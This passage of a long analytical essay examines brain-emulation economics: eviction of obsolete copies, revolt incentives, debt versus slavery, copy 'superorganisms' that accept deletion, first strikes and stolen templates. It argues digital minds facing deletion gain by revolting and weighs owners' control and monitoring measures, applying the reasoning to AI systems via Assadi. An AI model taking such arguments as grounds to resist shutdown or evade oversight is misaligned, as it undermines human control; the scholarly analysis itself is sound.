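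The argument assumes that lineages fight separately. *The Age of Em* places most emulations in a few big city-states and predicts that shifting coalitions of lineages will dominate politics within cities and firms. If two coalitions held most of the hardware, each would have few bystanders to worry about. Slow-growing lineages would also have a reason to join forces against fast-growing ones while they could still win.

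## Debt, eviction and revolt

The threat of being switched off may give members of a slow-growing lineage a more urgent reason to fight than their lineage's shrinking share. When a better template appears, copies of the old one can no longer pay their running costs, and their landlords switch them off. Competition by copying can therefore end millions of lives without an attack.

An emulated worker could run out of money quickly. Suppose an emulated programmer costs $1 an hour to run and earns $1.01. After a year of saving the extra cent, she has about $88. A newcomer then offers the same work for 20% less. If she matches that price, she earns about 81 cents an hour, loses 19 cents an hour and runs out of money in 19 days. If she had been earning $1.10 before the price cut, her savings would last about ten months. A copy still paying off a loan would have less time.

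Retraining would not save most emulations from eviction. Carl Shulman points out, in Overcoming Bias' *“Evicting” brain emulations*, that teaching every copy a new skill would be wasteful. Running a million copies of an emulation through a 1,000-hour course would cost $1 billion, but running one through it would cost only $1,000. A lender would therefore pay to train one copy, and duplicates of that copy would replace the rest.

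### The Alices and the Bobs

Shulman imagines a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all specialists in one programming language. A new language replaces theirs, and emulations called Bobs, who know it, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which Shulman calls the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions. He asks whether they would comply, or use politics and violence to get the capital they need to stay alive. Many other emulations expect to lose their places too, and might help them.

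His argument has four steps:

1. Owners of capital invest where returns are highest, so the most productive emulations become the great majority of the population.
2. These emulations don't keep most of the gains. Investors can choose among many people to scan and many emulations to train, and can rent hardware to any of them, so emulations without capital earn little more than their running costs.
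3. In politics and in violence, numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more than legal title.
4. Owners will therefore probably lose their property, unless they can reliably make emulations obey when obedience means deletion. They could do this by coercion or by controlling what emulations want.

One objection to the third step is that Google can cut the power. In a reply under the post, someone who appears to be Shulman agrees that owners might keep emulations on isolated hardware, but warns that isolating them without monitoring "might lead to regrets". If emulations do nearly all the work, the guards and technicians are emulations too, and many of them expect eviction.

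An Alice who expects deletion also has very little to lose. Let life after a successful revolt be worth 1 to her, let the life she gets by complying be worth R, and suppose a failed revolt costs her R. If p is the chance of success, she gains from revolting when

p > R

If complying means deletion, R is zero and any chance of success is enough. Google could deter her only by threatening something worse than deletion, such as torture, or by threatening someone she cares about.

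Human rebels often fail to organise because each hopes that others will take the risks. The Alices have less of this problem because they have almost the same mind and get the same news, so each can expect the others to decide as she does. But their similarity also helps Google, which can put one saved Alice through a simulated eviction to find out what the rest would do.

### Would they sit still for it?

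Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a broader objection a few days earlier, in comments reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Emulations Go Foom* (2008). He regarded emulations as modified humans who would resent exploitation as other humans do. He found it historically unrealistic that biological humans could trade smarter, faster and far more numerous minds as property, and that those minds would tolerate this for more than a week of human time (five years for an emulation running at 260 times human speed).

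Hanson replied that he had not assumed emulations would be slaves, and that he preferred free ones who rent or borrow their bodies. He asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich, and what social science Yudkowsky based this view on. Shulman answered that most genocides of the past hundred years had involved murdering an unusually prosperous minority and seizing its property.

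Even if Shulman is right about who the victims of genocides were, we can't estimate the risk without also knowing how many prosperous minorities lived in peace. Yudkowsky's objection is also incomplete, because speed gives emulations time to plan a revolt but no reason to start one. In Shulman's argument, eviction gives them that reason.

A revolt might not solve the rebels' problem for long, though. In the earlier wage model with a = 1/2, the owners of capital receive as much income as all the workers together. If the rebels seized everything and shared it equally, an emulation's income would rise from $1 to $2 an hour. If they then spent the extra on copies, their numbers would quadruple and each one's income would fall back to $1. To keep the gain, the rebels would also have to limit copying.

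### Who would be next

In 1994 Hanson compared an uprising by emulations to one by our children, who could refuse to repay their student loans or pay for their parents' Social Security. He argued that most societies contain groups that could take power if they coordinated, but that these groups rarely try. In his example, short people don't kill tall people, partly out of friendship and partly out of fear that blond people might be killed next.

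He noted that slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled, so he proposed integrating emulations, partly by letting them borrow and lend through the same institutions as everyone else. He advised against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

He gave no figures to show that revolt is rare. His comparison with short people also leaves out the Alices' grievance, which is that they expect to be deleted next month. But worry about who would be next might still restrain emulations that are not yet obsolete.

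In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi applies this idea to AI systems. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars. He thinks they don't because everyone else would realise that they might be next. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could take property from those who do nothing useful and leave workers alone. Assadi answered that today's workers will become useless too, and will then want to keep what they have saved.

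His answer works only for emulations with savings. The programmer has $88, which would earn her about $4.40 a month at a 5% monthly return. If running costs fall in proportion to speed, that would pay to run her indefinitely at 0.6% of her working speed, and she would experience about two days each year. She would lose this income if a revolt wrecked the financial system.

An emulation with debts and no savings is in the opposite position. She expects to be evicted under the existing rules, so a precedent for cancelling debts would help her. Shulman and Assadi both start from the fact that nearly everyone will become obsolete. Whether this leads the other emulations to side with the Alices or to defend property depends largely on whether they own more than they owe.

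### Buying peace

Hanson answered Shulman the next day in a post called *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, also in the Overcoming Bias collection. He wrote that lenders might have to guarantee emulations a retirement good enough for them to accept the loan, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual world. But he added that cultures that avoided such guarantees and had only rare revolts would have a large competitive advantage.

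This could undermine the guarantees. The programmer's retirement uses up the whole 1% margin in her wage, so a lineage that forgoes retirement can undercut her by 1%. Lenders would pay for retirements only if they expected revolts to cost them more. Each lender would also prefer that the others paid, because a revolt at one server farm threatens them all.

Hanson also listed six cheaper measures. Owners could:

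- build in devices that track and disable bodies due for repossession
- introduce better versions gradually, so that rebels can't easily agree on a moment to act
- avoid housing together copies that will become obsolete at the same time
- train each lineage in several trades, so that it survives when one of them disappears
- use emulations with no history of revolt, even in simulated revolts
- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and do the evicting

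Gradual replacement would reduce the risk of revolt, but only up to a point. Suppose Google evicts 1,000 of a million Alices each day. Those with one day left have little to lose, but there are few of them. An Alice with 500 days left has more reason to wait, but if a successful revolt would give her another 20 years, she still gains on average by joining when the chance of success is above about 7%.

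Training the lineage in several trades seems more promising, especially if lenders treat its members as a group. In 1994 Hanson suggested refusing loans to any emulation whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lending to the whole family. Alices who still had work in another trade would then lose from a revolt and have reason to prevent one. But if every Alice is obsolete, nobody would lend to them anyway, so the threat of refusing loans would not deter them. Making another Alice the landlord could also fail, because she may refuse to evict her own copies.

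More generally, Hanson thinks people can come to accept such deaths. He writes that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, and that most of those cultures were not totalitarian. But people may submit because they have no chance of winning, and the Alices might have one. Hanson's later review of the economics of slavery, Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, reports that working slaves to death led to more revolts. An emulation that works until its landlord deletes it is in a similar position to those slaves.

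### Consent given before copying

Unlike a human, an emulation can agree to the terms of its life before that life begins. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that a copy could start with certain resources on the understanding that its life will end when it can no longer pay. This would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but he thinks getting that acceptance would take much less selection than producing loyal devotion to a group. He compares these emulations to farmers, who long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough food.

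The comparison with farmers is imperfect because a farmer who lost his land could look for other work, while Alice's landlord owns the machine that keeps her alive.

The original consents before the copy exists. The copy remembers consenting, which makes this better than a parent's consent on behalf of a child. But the original may only be agreeing to someone else's death. If she collects a fee for each copy and keeps her own job, she has little reason to read the terms carefully. Her consent would mean more if the same terms applied to her, or if she expected an equal chance of waking up as the original or as any one of the copies. With 99 copies, she would then expect a 99% chance of being a copy who can be evicted.

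Consent also weakens with time. A copy of Alice made for an hour's work remembers agreeing to the deal that morning, but a copy who has worked for ten years has friends and plans that the woman who agreed never had. If she breaks the deal, a court would usually order her to pay money, but she has none.

Hanson wrote in 2008 that possible people, if they could take part in the deal, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman objected that possible future people can't take part in current deals. Hanson answered that no emulations exist yet, and that anyone today who can save some capital would benefit enormously if emulations multiplied without restraint. His claim about preferring a short life may well be right, and it is a good answer to the charge that creating Alice wronged her. But on the day of her eviction, Alice is choosing between dying and living longer, so she could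 resist even if she is glad that someone created her.

As a way to prevent revolt, then, prior consent has the same commitment problem as a growing lineage's promise not to use its future strength. The original can agree without giving up anything at the time, but a copy who later keeps the agreement loses everything. An Alice who keeps her promises even then would not revolt, and a lender could look for such people by running saved copies through simulated evictions. But as with the tests for aggression, even if none of 3,000 simulations ended in revolt, nearly 1,000 of a million Alices could still rebel.

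### Slaves, debtors and docile workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson hopes that biological humans can live as the retirees of the new economy, because emulations would depend on the same legal and financial systems and would have human friends. Caplan replied on Econlib in 2016 that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be about 40% a year.

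That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 260 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be about ten a year, and the annual risk would be 5%. The cumulative risk over 20 years would still exceed 60% if every generation were equally likely to try. Hanson replied, in an exchange Caplan quotes in a second Econlib post, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the era, which might last a year or two.

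But Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks most emulations would be docile slaves. He argues that most humans wouldn't regard emulations as human, and that their laws would reflect this. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and the copies' living conditions, and selecting for docility would make organised rebellion unlikely. The only selfish reason not to enslave workers, he says, is that owners don't know what each worker can do. With emulations, an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same of all the others under threat of pain.

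In a review, Hanson distinguishes full control, in which an owner directs a worker's actions and threatens pain, from looser arrangements. An owner can let a worker make many decisions and keep some of the income, or can only collect a debt and let the worker choose a job. Full control suited galleys, mines and cotton fields, but complex jobs depend on motivation and judgement. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex jobs, and concludes that "Debt should be good enough".

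Hanson's history is less reliable than his economics. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) objects that some of his statements are wrong. Hanson puts slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. So slavery can be much more common than he suggests.

Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about whether fear motivates skilled workers. Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and successfully under threat of execution. Hanson said that slaves under Stalin and the Nazis were not known for productivity, and that according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for routine physical work. Caplan is right that this research mostly covers people who can quit, but one successful weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy.

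Low wages may do more than either argument to limit slavery. If a free emulation will work for $1.10 an hour and costs $1 to run, owning her saves at most 10 cents an hour. Guards, sabotage and poor motivation could easily cost more. A commenter under Hanson's review points out that at a margin of 0.1%, even very cheap monitoring would use up the gain.

Humans would also find it difficult to monitor emulations. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's five-step argument, notes that an owner who checked once a day would see an ordinary emulated worker only once every three or four years as the worker experiences time. Other emulations could watch the worker, but then the owner would have to trust them.

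Caplan answers that docile workers need little watching. In a later Econlib (2016) post, he notes that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and says that emulation is a quicker way to get the same result. Hanson had already objected, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Hanson adds that the trait psychologists call passivity, which includes docility, correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive.

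Hanson also argues in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the original brain. The first people scanned would therefore either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This gives the first volunteers some bargaining power but doesn't protect their later copies. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill every slave job.

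Caplan's most extreme claim, that emulations would have little human personality, looks weak, but his argument that they would be docile doesn't depend on it, or on slavery. A lender who deals only with free emulations would still prefer those who repay their loans and leave quietly when they can't. If two lineages work equally well, the one less likely to revolt is the better investment.

### Obedience and conquest

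Shulman thought this kind of obedience would create a different danger. He argued that biological humans could keep their wealth in Hanson's scenario only if whole lineages of emulations regularly submitted to genocide while most others expected the same fate. Emulations that refused might take their owners' property. But if owners could make emulations that obedient, someone could also use an obedient population to build a singleton, a single authority able to prevent any challenge to its rule, and might then take everyone's property.

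Hanson denied that his scenario required pathological obedience. He noted that lenders already repossess cars and employers check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and he did not see how these practices would lead to a totalitarian world government. Shulman agreed that such methods could support many kinds of society, including Hanson's, but thought a leading power would be tempted to use them to seize control.

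The dilemma depends on how owners prevent revolt. Retirement funds, gradual replacement and work in several trades give emulations something to lose by revolting, and would be of little use to a conqueror. Devices that disable disobedient emulations and thousands of tests for obedience would be useful to a conqueror. Someone who would accept her own deletion might still refuse to kill others, but a government that can test for willingness to be deleted can also test for willingness to kill, and then copy whoever passes both tests. Because retirement funds cost lenders money for every emulation, while an obedient template costs almost nothing to copy, competition would push owners towards the methods that a conqueror could use.

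## Groups of copies that accept the loss of members

The labour market could produce an obedient population, so a conqueror might not need to breed one. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, would out-earn everyone else.

### How deletion raises output

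People work at their best for only part of the day, because they get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. An emulation's owner could regularly save the emulation's state, find the saved state that worked best, and load a copy of it whenever a short job came in. The owner would delete each copy once it finished its job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour.

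A rough calculation supports him. Suppose an ordinary emulation works eight hours a day at an average of 70% of her peak and rests for the other sixteen on the same hardware. She does 5.6 peak hours of work a day. If the hardware instead ran a fresh copy of her at her peak every hour, it would do 24 peak hours of work a day, 4.3 times as much, and its owner would delete 24 copies a day.

However, each copy starts without knowing what the last one did. If briefing takes up a quarter of every hour, the advantage falls from 4.3 times to 3.2. Shulman suggests briefing one copy, saving it again, and making the others from the new save. That would work well for a thousand separate queries about one statute, but not for a long negotiation in which each hour depends on the one before.

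He expects a larger gain from training. A superorganism could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different courses, test them all, make the best the template for the next round and delete the rest. The copies start identical, so differences in their results must come from the courses or luck, and retesting would remove most of the luck.

Suppose that after a training course, the copies' output varies with a standard deviation of 5% of the average. The best of 1,000 copies will then be about 16% better than average. If each copy costs $1 an hour to run, putting all 1,000 through a 1,000-hour course costs $1 million. Ten such rounds would make the template 4.5 times as productive if each helped as much as the first, but later rounds would probably help less. Using a million copies per round would cost 1,000 times as much and raise the gain per round only from 16% to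 24%.

The 999 losers in each round would still be competent workers, but copies of the winner would soon undercut them by about 14%. A lineage whose members object to deletion would have to support the losers or fight them.

Shulman also imagines altering the emulation software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or different genes. He expects most changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it work better. Rivals could adopt any improvement that works on everyone, but improvements that depend on the quirks of one brain would give a lasting lead to the lineage that ran the experiments.

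The last advantage is trust. A group could test saved emulations for loyalty, much as employers would test them for aggression, and could also inspect the running software. It could then delete each working copy before experience changed its values, though replacing copies can't correct a fault in the save itself. If 1% of copies turned disloyal for each year they lived, an army of a million whose soldiers each served one year, with staggered start dates, would have about 5,000 disloyal soldiers at any time. Replacing every soldier daily with a fresh copy of the same save would cut that to about 14.

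### Winning by reproduction

If a lawyer who gets 2% more done can put her rivals out of work, a superorganism can take over a trade without fighting. If it gets 4.3 times as much work out of each hour of hardware and copies itself without limit, an ordinary emulation will end up earning about 23 cents for every $1 spent running it.

Unlimited copying would leave even the superorganism with no profit to pay for experiments. Software companies limit copying with patents and copyrights, but firms would be more tempted to pirate emulated labour than any program now, because it would be such a large part of their costs. Shulman points out that a superorganism doesn't need a court to limit its own numbers, because its members all want the same thing. Suppose it supplies just enough workers to hold the price of an ordinary hour's work at 99 cents. Its rivals, who need $1, still go out of business,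 and it keeps 76 cents of each 99 as profit. Competition from a second superorganism with the same skills would remove most of that profit. Until one appeared, the first could use its numbers to build wealth, which it could spend on weapons if it wanted them.

Governments could forbid such groups. Shulman doubts that a ban would last, because a country that enforced one might soon fall far behind a country that didn't. If one economy doubles every four weeks and another every three, the second will be 20 times the size of the first after a year, if they start out equal. The slower country might then repeal its ban, or the faster one might disarm it. He therefore expects superorganisms to make up most of the population unless some world authority controls the competition, and he thinks superorganisms could help build such an authority.

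### What Hamilton's rule predicts

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an animal that helps another at its own expense. It does so when

r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the animal that receives the help, C is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. If all the lives at stake are worth the same, selection favours an animal that dies to save more than two siblings or more than eight cousins. Copies of one emulation start with an r of 1, so it is enough to save more than one.

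Emulations would pass on learned values as well as genes, so r has to measure whether other copies still share the willingness to help. Let s be the chance that another member of the lineage has it, and p the share of the whole population that does. Then

r = (s − p)/(1 − p)

A little drift matters much more once superorganisms are common. With fresh copies, s and r are both 1. If drift lowers s to 0.95 while hardly anyone outside the lineage shares the trait, r is still about 0.95. But if 90% of all emulations have the trait, the same drift lowers r to 0.5, and selection then favours dying only if it saves more than two of one's own copies.

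A lineage also loses far less from a deletion than an animal loses by dying. If a copy is deleted after an hour, the lineage loses an hour of memories and can immediately run another copy on the same hardware, so even a small benefit can outweigh the loss.

However, a high r doesn't favor sacrifice unless the sacrifice helps relatives. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* gives the marbled crayfish, which reproduces by cloning, as an example of a population explosion. But these crayfish don't form colonies or armies, since one crayfish can do little for the others by dying.

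### Why anyone would agree to it

Hamilton's rule predicts which traits spread, not what the first people scanned would want. Their instincts come from a world without copies, but Shulman thinks some people already hold beliefs that would let them accept the loss of copies. Many who have considered the matter agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has the right psychological connections to you, such as your memories and intentions, rather than personal identity.

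In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But as Shulman notes, the person in this case has a successor. A copy deleted after an hour's work has only siblings made from the same saved state, who never lived through that hour. To accept deletion, the copy would need a broader view of survival than the survey covered.

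Some people might accept the loss of copies without any such view. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies continued her projects. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to encourage this attitude in them. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other.

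### Why near-identical copies might still quarrel

In 2008, two years before the paper came out, Hanson was sceptical that copies would be loyal to each other. He asked whether people had ever seen twins fight or ideologues split into factions. Twins are weak evidence. Identical twins share all their genes, but they are too rare for natural selection to have done much to make them loyal to each other, and they don't share memories. Ideologues are a better comparison, because they share aims and beliefs but still fall out.

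Copies could come into conflict because they are alike. All the copies of Hanson's contract lawyer love the same spouse and want the same paintings, so if each puts herself first, they become rivals. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about superorganisms similarly argues that emulations gain no advantage from all believing that the individual comes first, while those who put the group's needs above their own lives can disagree about nearly everything else.

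Differences in belief could also divide copies that want the same thing. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models agents who investigate several questions by running tests and sharing the evidence. The agents tend to mistrust evidence from those whose beliefs differ from theirs, and they form factions that disagree on several questions at once. Two teams of copies sent to different cities could split in this way over whether a rival is preparing to attack, even though both wanted to protect the same lineage.

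Copies may also expect too much of each other. The blog post *your clone wants to kill you because you assumed too much* argues that people are bad at predicting how they will feel and act in a new situation, so they will misjudge copies who are already in one. For example, its writer expected to hate managing people but enjoyed it.

Hanson thinks copies would soon become different people. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), he leaned towards treating them mostly as separate individuals rather than as clans, though he thought nobody should be very confident about such questions. Hughes agreed, except about copies so tightly networked that they never form separate selves.

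Frequent resets would prevent most of these quarrels among ordinary workers and soldiers, who wouldn't live long enough to join a faction. Planners are harder to reset because they have to compare the results of last year's trials and decide which save to use next, and a planner who goes back to an old save forgets what she was planning. A superorganism is therefore most likely to split among its planners.

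### A first strike that costs nine lives in ten

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That risk deters inhabitants who care mainly about themselves, since each would face a 90% chance of death. Shulman argues that the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion for a superorganism, because the superorganism would soon build new hardware with the spoils of war and fill it with copies.

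A group reduced to 10% of its original size must grow tenfold to recover, which is about 3.3 doublings. That takes a little over three months if hardware doubles every month, or nearly seven years if it doubles every two years.

Shulman's comparison with everyday deletion isn't quite right, because retaliation would destroy the machines that deletion normally leaves intact. A superorganism that cares about its size would care about losing them. If growth had no limit, the attacker would always have a tenth of what it would have had in peace, so it would have no reason to attack unless it feared its rival or cared about its share of the total.

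A limit on land and energy changes the decision. Suppose each power has 100 units of hardware, hardware doubles every month, and there is enough land and energy for 10,000 units in total. If the two powers stayed at peace, they would split that total equally.

| Months from now | Each power's units in peace | Attacker's units after the war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 800 | 80 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 640 |
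| 9 | 5,000 | 5,120 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The attacker is behind for nine months and then permanently has twice as much. A superorganism that judges outcomes by its number of units and can wait a year would attack, if the surviving 10% included working chip factories and power stations.

Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening to kill people who would rather live. Against a superorganism, a defender would have to threaten whatever the group needs to regrow. Its saved templates would be hard to threaten because they are easy to hide. If a retaliatory strike has a 99% chance of destroying any one backup, and the chances are independent, it has a 37% chance of destroying all of 100 backups and almost no chance of destroying all of 1,000. Better targets would be factories, power stations, and land that a strike would leave unusable for years.

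A third power could restore deterrence. If it also has 100 units and stays out of the war, the attacker's share drops from a third of the total to an eleventh, and the third power, now ten times its size, can destroy it. Two superorganisms with no third power nearby would be in the most danger. Each would know that the other could accept the losses, and might lose everything if it waited instead of striking first, which would leave it with a tenth of its units and no rival.

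Emulations who care about themselves might also be harder to deter than Shulman supposes. If their backups survived the retaliation, their government could restore all of them after 3.3 doublings, and those who regard restoration as survival would have lost only some memories and a few months. But they would have to trust the government to restore them rather than fill the new hardware with copies of its most productive workers, and an emulation on a subsistence wage has little reason to. So fear of retaliation depends on how safe the backups are and who controls them, as well as on loyalty.

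### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in 2011 on Overcoming Bias. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but says shared values are neither necessary nor sufficient for those gains.

Suppose ten identical copies have to guard ten server halls and can't communicate. All of them want every hall guarded. If they reason in exactly the same way, they will all go to the same hall. If each picks a hall at random, they will cover between six and seven on average. A list assigning each copy to a different hall would solve the problem, but such a list would work just as well for ten paid guards who were strangers to each other.

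Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that every part of a large mind could share with almost no effort. He doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it so neatly. When different parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Copying a whole mind avoids the need to isolate its values, but only until the copies start to learn, because learning may change their values.

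Resetting copies discards their innovations. Copies that work at different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

A technology discussed in *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) might remove this difficulty. It would connect brains much as the two halves of one brain are connected, so that each mind could consciously use what the others know. Merged minds could also assure each other that they were committed to a common goal. But they may later want to separate. Two communists, for example, might merge, study communism further and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

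Without merging copies, a superorganism could keep a separate template for each trade and update it periodically. If the best methods in a trade improve by 1% a month, workers copied from a year-old template are about 11% less productive than workers using the latest methods. This loss is small compared with a fourfold gain from peak copies, so Hanson's objection seems serious mainly for work that changes quickly, such as research. The templates would drift apart with each update, but far more slowly than a million copies that all lived for years.

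He also argues that evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, and that making them more loyal would weaken other traits, such as mental agility. This argument is less convincing, because human teams have rarely consisted of copies, so people who gave up too much for the group were often helping someone else's children. Evolution may have limited human loyalty for that reason, whether or not more loyalty would reduce mental agility.

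Hanson's case for property rights and contracts is stronger. Emulations would need them anyway to stop other lineages' copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a family of copies would take little extra effort. Contracts could also secure much of the gain from peak copying, because a copy that exists for only an hour has little time to change its mind about being deleted. If enough people will agree to such terms, a superorganism has no special advantage in short jobs. Contracts would help less with the training trials, where a copy may have to accept deletion after months of study, and they would not help between countries that recognise no common court.

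Finally, Hanson notes that one animal's brain has more unified values than its family or species, and that a team or firm has more unified values than a nation. He argues that making values easier to share would make groups somewhat larger, but not the size of a civilisation. In a note added later, he accepts that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it a bit easier to coordinate.

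In nature, this pattern arises partly because relatedness falls as families grow, from 1/2 for siblings to 1/8 for first cousins and 1/32 for second cousins. Relatedness among fresh copies stays at 1 however many there are, so biology supports Hanson's argument less than it seems to. Firms and nations are better evidence for it, because distance and differences in information would also divide large groups of copies.

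Large human groups can also get members without close ties to risk their lives, so dangerous cooperation doesn't require copies. Richerson (2013), in *Human Cooperation*, describes the Turkana of northern Kenya, a people of about a million who raid cattle in parties of several hundred drawn from many sections of the tribe. No raider can know the reputations of all the others, but everyone knows the rules for raids. A raid is far less deadly, though, than a war that kills nine in ten.

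### Size and willingness to die

Hanson's objection about scale applies to only some of the advantages that Shulman claims.

| Advantage | Must members accept deletion? | Must the group be large? |
|---|---|---|
| Peak copies for short jobs | Yes | No |
| Training trials | Yes | No, about 1,000 copies would do |
| Resets that keep loyalties fixed | Yes | No |
| Limiting copies to keep prices up | No | Yes, it must dominate a trade |
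| Attacking despite 90% losses | Yes, at least those who decide | Not necessarily |

The last row matters most for war. Shulman describes a country populated entirely by superorganisms, and Hanson is probably right that a whole country with one set of values would be hard to create and maintain. But a country could have a billion ordinary inhabitants and a missile command staffed by a few thousand copies of one loyal officer. The inhabitants would fear retaliation as much as anyone does now, but they wouldn't decide whether to launch. Many companies are at least as large as that command, and Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate well on that scale.

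## Stolen copies, attacks on computers and the first developer's lead

Emulations allow a kind of conflict somewhere between breeding and war. A lineage that takes over a rival's computers gains room for its own copies, and a thief who steals a template can run it on as many machines as he has. A country that staffs its missile command with copies of one loyal officer therefore has to keep anyone else from getting her template.

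### One stolen copy

Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security, because a thief could turn one stolen copy into millions of hidden slaves. Some might prefer the safety of a physical body, and many might be wary of travelling over a communication line without strong cryptography.

A stolen mind is harder to recover than a stolen car. The thief takes a copy, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Even if the police find and free a million copies, they can't be sure there isn't another one on a disk somewhere.

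A lineage also becomes easier to steal from as it grows, because every copy contains the whole mind. If each copy has a one in a million chance of being stolen each year, a lineage of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of having at least one stolen in a year, while a lineage of a million has a 63% chance.

Pirates who want money would gain little from most emulations, though. In the earlier wage model, competition among ten lineages brought the wage down to $1.05 an hour for workers who cost $1 an hour to run. A pirate with a million slaves would make $50,000 an hour, and he would lose even that if hiding and guarding them added 5% to his costs. A lineage without competitors kept the wage at $2, so a million stolen copies of its workers would bring in about $1 million an hour. The emulations most at risk are those whose lineages have kept their numbers low to protect their wages. Limiting their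 numbers would no longer protect those wages once pirates started selling the same work.

A thief might also want information. A stolen copy of an enemy's chief planner knows everything the planner knew when she was last saved, and her captors can question fresh copies of her until one answers. They could also show her a fake crisis and see what orders she gives. An owner who discovers the theft would have to change every plan she knew about and give her job to someone who thinks differently.

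### Stealing machines

Taking over hardware affects the balance between lineages more directly. Suppose two lineages start with 50 units of hardware each. One buys more and grows by 10% a month. The other buys nothing, but at the end of each month it breaks into a fixed fraction of its rival's machines and keeps them. This is the position after a year:

| Machines stolen each month | Buyer's units | Thief's units | Thief's share |
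|---|---|---|---|
| None | 157 | 50 | 24% |
| 1% | 139 | 61 | 30% |
| 5% | 85 | 93 | 52% |
| 15% | 22 | 120 | 84% |

The thief ends up with more than half of all the hardware if it can take about 4.6% of its rival's machines a month. But if it had instead bought hardware and grown by 10% a month like its rival, it would have had 157 units, more than it could get at any rate of theft. As with war, stealing appeals mainly to a lineage that cares about its share of the total, or that can't grow quickly without stealing.

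Theft could be more tempting than war because it leaves the machines intact and the victim may not know whom to blame. If ten rivals are equally likely to have broken in, a victim who retaliates against one of them has a 90% chance of hitting the wrong one.

### What happens if attackers always win

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg treat computer security as central to the dangers of emulation. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if cycles are easy to steal.

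The forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* reports that one of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". In such a world, theft could stop growth. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and earns its owner $100 a month after expenses. If thieves take a tenth of all machines each month, an owner keeps a machine for ten months on average and only just gets her money back. If they take a fifth, she recovers half. Nobody would then build machines for profit, and the population explosion would stop. Lineages would fight over existing hardware, since fighting is most likely to be worthwhile when the stock is fixed.

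Owners could disconnect their machines from the network, but an emulated lawyer on a disconnected machine couldn't easily sell her services. Isolation would suit saved templates and military planners much better than the workers who earn a lineage's income.

Emulation would not obviously help attackers more than defenders, since both could run thousands of copies of their best security experts. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. If each side finds half, the attacker is practically certain to have at least one flaw that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 99%, the chance drops to 63%, and if each finds 99.99%, it is only 1%. Cheap labour on both sides could therefore eventually favour defence, provided defenders can repair what they find and the repairs don't create new flaws.

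Repairs may be the hard part of securing computers. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), which is about AI and not emulation, Eckersley said he believed that truly secure systems would require engineers to rebuild hardware from the ground up. Many computers contain smaller components designed in the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. He also said that AI researchers in companies have more incentive to be first than to be secure, and emulation companies racing each other would have the same incentive. The early years could therefore be the most dangerous, because much of the hardware would still be old and the first emulated defenders would only be starting work.

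### Open development

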